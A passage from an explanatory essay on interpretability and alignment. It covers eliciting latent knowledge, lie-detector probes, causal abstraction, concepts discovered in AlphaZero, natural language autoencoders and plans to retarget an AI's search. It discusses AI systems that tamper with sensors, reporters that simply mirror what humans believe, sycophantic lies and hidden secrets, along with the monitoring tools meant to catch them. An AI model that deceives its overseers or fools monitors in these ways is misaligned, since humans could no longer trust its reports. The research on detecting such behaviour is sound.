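In these cases a new test set exposed the mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where people can't label the examples that would expose the mistake. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge a plan by its predicted footage. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine.

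To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses that calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They describe two reporters that training might produce.

The *direct translator* calculates its answer from the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe, and answers with that.

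| What happens | What people see | Label for "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber holds a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the diamond | The robber's hand and the edge of the photograph | No | No | No |
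| New case: a robber takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect fake picture | The diamond on its pedestal | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all three labelled cases right, so they have the same training loss. They differ only in the last case, which is the one that matters. Convergence doesn't solve this problem, because the labels fit the human simulator and the direct translator equally well. It can only ensure that the direct translator exists, which it does if people's concept of where the diamond is can be computed from the predictor's variables.

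Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If people are fooled even once in the training data, the human simulator copies their mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a mild real example in a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Human judges had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. The researchers tested several probes on sentences where the label and the vote differed. One autoencoder feature, which responded to ungrammatical text, agreed with the vote more often than a probe that combined 128 features. That probe agreed with the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe. The vote is only a proxy for the correct labels, but the result gives some support to Jenner's advice to start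 from an existing variable, since a probe with fewer adjustable weights is less able to fit labelling mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues considered getting labels from a trusted person who knows more than the camera shows because they operate the vault themselves. This person would try to fool the observers and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't check. A reporter that imitates the observers would then get the case wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would still match every label. This second reporter would fail only when the AI system used a method of tampering that no person would think of.

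A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of cases with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the proposal would penalise it by rewarding reporters that respond to what is actually happening. But a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the two cases.

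*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem for training that rewards answers according to an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the most reward in all circumstances will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce an imitator. For example, if an engineer labels every program in the training data correctly, the system could learn to predict either which programs work or which ones the engineer would approve. These predictions differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find.

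The theorem assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when they share every concept. It shows that training can fail to produce honest answers, but not how often this would happen. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour alone.

A probe can use only a simple function of the network's activations. This limit could favour the direct translator, because imitating a person's reasoning about a video may take far more calculation than a linear map can do. But the advantage disappears if the network has already calculated what a person would say. Language models probably do calculate this, because it helps them predict what people write.

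### How probes do on new data

Researchers have tried to build lie detectors by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. Early probes did well on statements like those in their training data but failed on simple variations, such as negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that these probes might have found something merely correlated with truth in the training data.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They first collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers then put the true and false answers after the same role-playing instruction, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the instruction.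 Many of the probes failed.

To find out why, they made three more datasets, each of which separates truth from something that usually accompanies it:

- *Likelihood.* Models usually give true answers a higher probability. The researchers showed the model examples of questions with false answers, along with a rule that rewarded false answers, until a false answer became the likelier one.
- *A persona's belief.* The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so.
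- *Compliance.* The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts and on examples in which the answers conflicted with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and also did best on the role-playing answers. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and the earlier failures came at least partly from the choice of training examples.

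*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as scientific facts or facts within a story, worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. They did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. The model has a general direction for truth, but training a probe on only one kind of example doesn't locate it.

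They also found that the angle between two probes' directions poorly predicts whether one probe will work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). The correlation between the two probes' readings on that data is a much better predictor (R² = 0.98). Activations barely vary along most of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can have quite different directions and still give nearly the same readings.

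*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also reports that linear probes can tell correct answers from incorrect ones within each dataset, but that the relation between correctness and the activations changes across datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) nearly closed the gap between deception probes' performance on their training data and on new data by restricting the probes to a few well-chosen directions of variation in the activations. When a language model chose the directions from examples, without labels from the new data, the restriction closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

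A probe's high score on new data still needs to be compared with a simple baseline. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies perfectly in the other two. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have recognised the template instead.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier that saw only the text. The probes' AUC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20 on one set of prompts and by 0.03 to 0.20 on another. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They had therefore partly learned how harmful a request sounds, which is close to what the human simulator would report.

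Some probes do keep working when the model or the text changes. Tsatsos trained his probes on four language models, and they still worked, unchanged, on later versions of the same models. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe detected when a model had mixed up which details in a text belonged together. It still outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10 when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material.

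### Swapping a variable

Even a probe that works on every new dataset shows only that the information is accessible. To test whether the network uses that information, an investigator has to change the variable and check whether the output changes in the right way.

Causal abstraction gives a precise way to test a claim about where a network represents a concept. The investigator proposes a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, and specifies which part of the activation holds each variable. She then runs the network on two inputs and copies one variable's part of the activation from the second run into the first. If her account is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory.

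Network B in the gearbox example stores (ω + T, ω − T). Suppose its next layer adds the two entries to forecast how far the gear will turn in two seconds, which is 2ω. A gear with ω = 3 and T = 5 has the activation (8, −2) and a forecast of 6. A second gear, with ω = 1 and T = 4, has the activation (5, −3) and a forecast of 2.

An investigator who thinks that velocity is half the sum of the entries replaces the first gear's velocity with the second gear's, which is 1, and keeps the first gear's temperature at 5. The activation becomes (1 + 5, 1 − 5) = (6, −4), and the forecast is 2, as her algorithm predicts. Someone who thinks that the first entry is velocity would copy only the second gear's first entry, which is 5, and get (5, −2). The forecast would then be 3, which is wrong for either gear's velocity.

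Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. They often don't know which direction holds a variable, so distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations that makes as many swaps as possible succeed. It uses the algorithm's predictions in place of labels. Unlike a probe, the search can't succeed with a variable that has no effect on the output, unless the search itself creates an effect.

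Intervening on a network's activations can show whether the network uses the variable a probe finds. In *Legible Failures*, when the probe disagreed with a model's answer, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along the directions for particular kinds of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. The direction that is best for reading truth in every setting may therefore play little part in producing true answers.

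### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Some concepts may not lie along straight directions, and finding them could require a more flexible map than a rotation. But the map needs some restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any, under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task passes the swapping test for every algorithm that solves the same task, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses.

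The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Under the first assumption, every activation the network produces corresponds to exactly one input, so an unrestricted map can assign each activation the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. Under the second, when a swap calls for a different output, the map can turn the swapped values into an activation that produces that output. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, so a successful swap is not evidence of how the network normally calculates.

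The researchers also showed that training can find such maps. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models of several sizes. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

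On a second task, which involved comparing pairs of inputs, the researchers used rotations and found the algorithm's variables more easily in the early layers of a small network than in its last hidden layer. With nonlinear maps this difference disappeared, so the results no longer showed where the network held the variables. One of the three algorithms they tried on this task never fitted well, which they think is because their map was not flexible enough.

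### Many explanations of one small network

Non-uniqueness also arises with much simpler maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for them to go through the possible explanations one by one.

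They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found 536 on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed every swapping test. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

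The same thing happened across many such networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These networks may exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so testing offers few chances to rule out an explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that networks that perform more tasks allow fewer of them. But the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

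### Stricter tests

One response is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained language model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own ability. A test that measures the network and not the map should behave this way. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, which an investigator may want to test. Sutter and colleagues say that they can't justify the restriction formally, and that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

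Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a flexible enough probe can memorise its labels. They have tried measuring how well a probe can learn random labels and weighing its accuracy against its complexity. These methods reveal some bad probes, but there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much.

Others don't think an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. That is reasonable when competing explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters. But if two of them place XOR in different neurons, they will usually predict different results when someone alters a neuron that only one of them includes. An investigator can then run that experiment and reject at least one of them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring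 explanations to account for the parts of the network they leave out. They don't expect a preference for the simplest explanation to settle the matter by itself.

The most useful requirement is that a map or probe should work on cases unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed on sentences with names absent from training. This is good evidence that the maps had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. Testing on French sentences also revealed the problem with the "living room" feature.

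Such a test needs cases where the possible variables have different values and the investigator knows the right answer. Von Klinski and colleagues could create these cases because they knew that the Earth is round, whatever role the model was playing. In the vault, the deciding case is one where people are fooled, so nobody can supply the label. Friedl and colleagues suggest practising on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. The researchers would know the answers and could check whether a method that uses only ordinary labels finds that knowledge or just predicts what people would say.

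## Can an abstraction be read out when people do not share it?

Probes need labelled examples, so they can only find concepts that somebody already has. A network that outperforms people may also use abstractions nobody has named, and those may be the ones people most want to read. Chess is the best-studied case, because programs play it far better than any person and players can compare the programs' strategies with centuries of recorded games.

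### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result, and a search procedure uses the network to explore continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network's activations. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers had turned ideas such as king safety into formulas, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

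The probes generally did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network. Their accuracy began to rise quickly after about 32,000 training steps. It typically increased over the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues interpret the rise as an increase in the information that an observer limited to linear readouts can use.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports a regression that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. The fitted weights settled near the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. This is good evidence for convergence, since AlphaZero had no human games to imitate.

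The match is incomplete, however. Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, but later became harder. When the researchers broke down the activations without using labels, they couldn't explain most of what they found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

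A probe score can fall even if a network has not moved on to concepts foreign to people. The network may have stored the same concept in a form that a linear probe misses, or the label may be a crude version of the concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange that a human player would anticipate. They suspect that Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search rather than in its scoring formula, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them.

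The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) warned that if strong networks' representations bore no resemblance to human concepts, people would have only a limited ability to understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions. A later team, which included some of the same researchers, investigated what people could do in that case.

### Extracting concepts without human labels

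Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, replaced human labels with AlphaZero's own choices. In each position, the search produces a line of play AlphaZero chooses and others it rejects. The researchers looked for a sparse list of weights v whose readout v·z, where z is a layer's activation, is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, the readout should be lower. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training, they started from positions where two late versions disagreed about the best move.

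This gave them many candidate vectors, which they filtered in two steps.

1. *Teachability.* For each vector, they collected prototypes, meaning positions where the same readout separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. As a student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

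2. *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions of the activations in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%.

About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both steps. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more on new examples of it than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may be that prototypes are better teaching material in general.

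The novelty test also shows only that AlphaZero's games describe a vector better than human games do, so a person may still have had the idea before.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The players first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

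| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The paper prints player 4's final score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6% that it reports fits 16.)

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error.

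The players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but it is less clear that they learned its concepts. Studying the solutions may simply have encouraged them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this, and the researchers had made the same comparison with the student networks. Every puzzle was an example of one of the concepts, so the test also couldn't show whether a player would recognise positions where a concept doesn't apply.

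The researchers had trouble saying what the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Even so, one player's score on this concept's puzzles rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The researchers could locate the concept in a layer and calculate its readout for any position, but they could not define it.

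### A biomarker found in a network

The same approach could lead to scientific discoveries. Goodfire reports that its researchers found a previously unknown class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, of Alzheimer's disease. They found it as a curve in the activations of an epigenomic model, a network trained on data about chemical changes that affect how genes work.

Goodfire's overview mentions the finding in one sentence and gives no outside check, so the finding is weak evidence that people can extract new science in this way. Outside researchers could check the biomarker without first understanding it, by measuring it in new patients and seeing whether it predicts who has the disease.

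### Training a model to describe activations

Vectors and curves still leave someone to work out what they mean. A newer approach trains a language model to do this in words. An activation oracle, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Activation Oracles*, is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about that model's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

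h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

They trained oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about hidden instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the point where the activation came from.

To check the answers, they used models with planted secrets. One set of models had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It correctly answered questions about the person, such as their favourite food, about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess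 wrongly and give no sign of uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the training data and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and a stronger injected signal.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a short English description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description against it directly. The method instead judges a description by how closely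 the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

### What a successful reconstruction proves

The best of these systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered that figure only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code.

But a description can identify an activation without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by first training a verbaliser on deliberately false descriptions. After further training, the system recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal verbaliser's claims were plausible. One likely reason both systems recovered so much variance is that their descriptions usually quoted the last word of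 the text correctly, which accounts for much of the reconstruction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand a description correctly. Suppose a verbaliser for the gearbox network swaps the words "fast" and "hot" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstruction is just as good, but a reader will mistake a hot gear for a fast one. In the same way, someone can rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights.

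Denamganaï also tested how much the descriptions help a reader. Readers could usually tell which conversation a description came from, but the descriptions helped much less when readers had to choose between a true account of the conversation and close but false ones. With the descriptions for one model, a language model acting as the reader closed only 12% of the gap between its score with shuffled descriptions and a perfect score. With those for another model, it closed about 25%. With the conversation itself, it closed 92% to 100%. In a separate test, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

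Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the criterion itself, because reconstruction only requires a description to identify the activation. They prefer to test explanations by intervention, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did some tests of this kind. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and added the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to the model. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

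The researchers also confirmed one finding with evidence from outside the network. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This was a real discovery from a model's internals, though it was about the model rather than the wider world.

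### Can human words describe a concept that people lack?

None of these tests involved a concept that people lack. The secrets were ordinary words, and the facts were about food and sport. The most impressive result, from Bazzani and Mossing (2026) in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also involved concepts that people have had for a long time. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, a writer's native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions therefore revealed things that the model represented but couldn't report when asked.

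Words can describe a foreign concept if it is a short combination of familiar ones. If a network tracked a gear's velocity plus half its temperature, a sentence could define that quantity even if no engineer had ever used it. For other concepts, Schut and colleagues suggest that people may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make the concept resemble ideas they already have.

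Training also pushes the descriptions towards familiar ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text and penalised it for moving too far from that style. These measures help prevent the two models from developing a private language, but they may also lead the verbaliser to leave out whatever Claude would not have written. The missing 20% to 40% of the variance could include foreign concepts, but it could also be noise or familiar details that didn't fit in a short description.

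Labels in familiar terms can hide a concept even when people have it. Goodfire found a surface in a language model's activations on which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The automatic labels for the sparse autoencoder features that make up this surface included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about the word "correlation", but none were about rhyme. If the surface had represented a concept unknown to people, a reader of those labels would have had no reason to suspect it.

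### Concepts that people could learn, and concepts they could not

The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for concepts that people lack but can learn. In Jenner and colleagues' version, general-purpose learners can acquire any abstraction in the shared set, but they need not already have them all. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples, that is what the hypothesis would predict.

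A concept that people could never learn would count against the hypothesis only if it were a natural abstraction, one that many other kinds of learner also used. A single network might rely on a weighted sum of several hundred details of a chess position through an accident of training. No player could keep track of that sum during a game, but the hypothesis is compatible with a network having some concepts that aren't natural.

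Showing that people can learn a concept is much easier than showing that they can't. All four players improved overall, and where one made no progress on a particular concept, the reason may have been limited time or having only four worked examples. The teachability filter doesn't establish which concepts people can learn either, because its students were earlier versions of the same network. People might be able to learn some of the concepts it rejected and never learn some that it accepted.

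People therefore don't need to share an abstraction to locate it or read its value. A computer can calculate the weighted sum for any position, whether or not anyone understands what it represents. But a reading is much easier to check when people share the abstraction. An investigator who reads a gear's velocity from a network can compare it with a speedometer. She can't check a readout of one of AlphaZero's unnamed concepts this way, because the vector is the only definition anyone has.

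The remaining checks test the concept's consequences, such as whether it helps a new learner or predicts the network's next move. Chess suits these checks well because the result of a game shows whether a plan was good. When people can't judge the result themselves, a readout of an unfamiliar concept may still help them predict what a network will do, but they would have to learn at least part of the concept to decide whether they want the network to do it.

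## Which alignment plans need convergence, which need extraction, and which need both?

Most alignment plans concern concepts that people already have, such as honesty or what a user intends. They differ in whether the network's version of a concept has to match the human one, and whether anyone has to find the network's version inside it.

### Redirecting a planner

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed a plan that needs both convergence and extraction, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that AI systems develop a general-purpose search, an internal process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. A route finder is a simple example, because it returns a different route when someone enters a different destination. With good enough tools for reading networks, people would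 take three steps:

1. Find the network's concept for whatever the system should aim at, such as the user's intentions.
2. Find the search process, including the place where it takes in its goal.
3. Write the concept into that place.

The first step needs convergence, because otherwise the network may have no such concept. It also needs level 3 on the six-level scale (represented, accessible, identified, substitutable, causally used, faithfully explained). An accurate probe is not enough for level 3, since the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. The second step needs level 5, because the only way to show that part of an activation holds the goal is to change it and see the plans change to match. The third step needs something close to level 6, because the redirected system will plan in untested situations and people have to be able to predict what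 it will do there.

Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing out the target in the network's own concepts than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He also thinks people would probably have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't develop first.

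Alignment researchers distinguish between choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting a system to pursue it (inner alignment). Wentworth's plan would solve the second problem but not the first. He doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. The goal could also lose its clear meaning if the system revises its concepts as it learns.

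### Learning how networks store patterns

Wentworth's later work addresses the gap between convergence and extraction. *The Plan* (2023), his account of his research strategy, describes a "grand theorem" he hopes for, which would show that certain structures in a trained network tend to match natural abstractions in its environment, and that structures in the human brain match the same ones. Such a theorem would supply extraction as well as convergence, because people would then know which parts of a network to treat as its units and what each unit represents.

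Wentworth's update, *The Plan* (2025), splits the work in two. The "territory-first" part studies physical systems. In a box of gas, for example, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only quantities such as the total energy help to predict anything, whatever kind of mind is predicting. Natural latents belong to this part. Wentworth writes that they explain a lot about what information has to be passed around and much less about how to represent it.

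In the "mind-first" part, researchers would train a network on real-world data, ideally images or video, and work out what it represents and in what format. They would then repeat this with other architectures and datasets and look for regularities. Wentworth hopes to find general laws for how patterns in data get "burned in" to a network, without knowing beforehand what the patterns are. Someone who knew those laws could use them to find the abstractions in a new network.

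Unlike most of the similarity research described earlier, the proposal looks for convergence in how networks store concepts as well as in which concepts they have. It is at a very early stage. Wentworth calls this part wide open and offers only possible foundations, mainly singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss across all possible weights.

One commenter doubts that this theory is enough, because it describes an idealised learner that considers every setting of the weights, while real training moves in small steps. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing useful until all of them are in place. By the commenter's rough estimate, step-by-step training would need about e^(1000c) steps to find it, for some constant c. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, this falls to about e^(50c). The commenter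 hadn't fully worked out the argument. If it is right, how a network stores a pattern may depend on the order in which it learned the pieces, and a law that ignored this order would be incomplete.

### The chance that all the assumptions hold

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that an advanced network and people converge on the target concept. Given convergence, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that people can extract it, and given both, a 0.5 chance that the network has a search they can redirect. The chance that all three hold is

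0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

These numbers are only illustrative. Someone who treats convergence and extraction as a single claim would leave out one factor of 0.5 and get 0.4, twice the correct figure.

On these estimates, proof that convergence always holds would raise the joint chance only from 0.2 to 0.25. A method that could extract any shared concept would raise it to 0.4, which is a good reason to work on Wentworth's mind-first question. Certainty about the search would also raise it to 0.4. One commenter on the 2022 proposal pointed out that engineers might build the planner themselves, as they do in some kinds of reinforcement learning, instead of relying on training to produce one.

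A plan that needs only extraction has better odds. If people had a 0.25 chance of reading what they need even if concepts didn't converge, the total chance would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. Wentworth makes a related point in the 2023 version, that a theory joining convergence to extraction would still make much more powerful interpretability possible if general-purpose search turns out to be rare.

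Each of these figures is the probability that a plan's requirements hold, and a plan can still fail even if its requirements are met. For example, people could redirect a search perfectly but give it a bad goal.

### A match that is too loose for editing

Several of the studies described earlier count two directions as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Suppose an investigator has found a direction with a cosine of exactly 0.7 to the true one, and edits an activation by adding a vector of length 1 along it. The part of the edit that lies along the true direction has length 0.7. The rest is at right angles to it and has length

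√(1 − 0.7²) = √0.51 ≈ 0.71.

The edit therefore changes other things slightly more than it changes its target. Making the edit stronger doesn't help, because the unintended part grows too. To move the activation by a full unit along the true direction, the investigator has to add a vector of length 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, which increases the unintended part to 1.02.

| Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Unintended change for each unit of intended change |
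|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.10 |

How much harm this does depends on where the unintended part points. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an unintended part of size 0.71 spread evenly over the other 4,095 comes to about 0.01 in each, which may not matter. Network A from the gearbox example stores only velocity ω and temperature T, in separate entries, so all of the unintended part falls on temperature. An attempt to raise the velocity by 1 would raise it by 0.7 and the temperature by 0.71.

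A search can make the error much worse than a single edit does. Suppose a planner can use each unit of effort either to raise a gear's velocity by 1 or to raise its temperature by 10. Someone tries to make velocity the planner's goal but uses the imperfect direction, so the planner maximises 0.7ω + 0.71T. Each unit of effort adds 0.7 to this total if used on velocity and 7.1 if used on temperature, so the planner will only heat the gear.

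Wentworth argues in the 2023 version that approximation does no harm as long as it holds everywhere. Let U be the value that people place on a plan and V the value that the system uses, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best plan according to V and y is the best according to U, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε,

so the system's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. The blend of velocity and temperature fails this condition because its error grows without limit as the gear heats up. Testing the direction on ordinary gears would not reveal the problem if their temperatures hardly varied.

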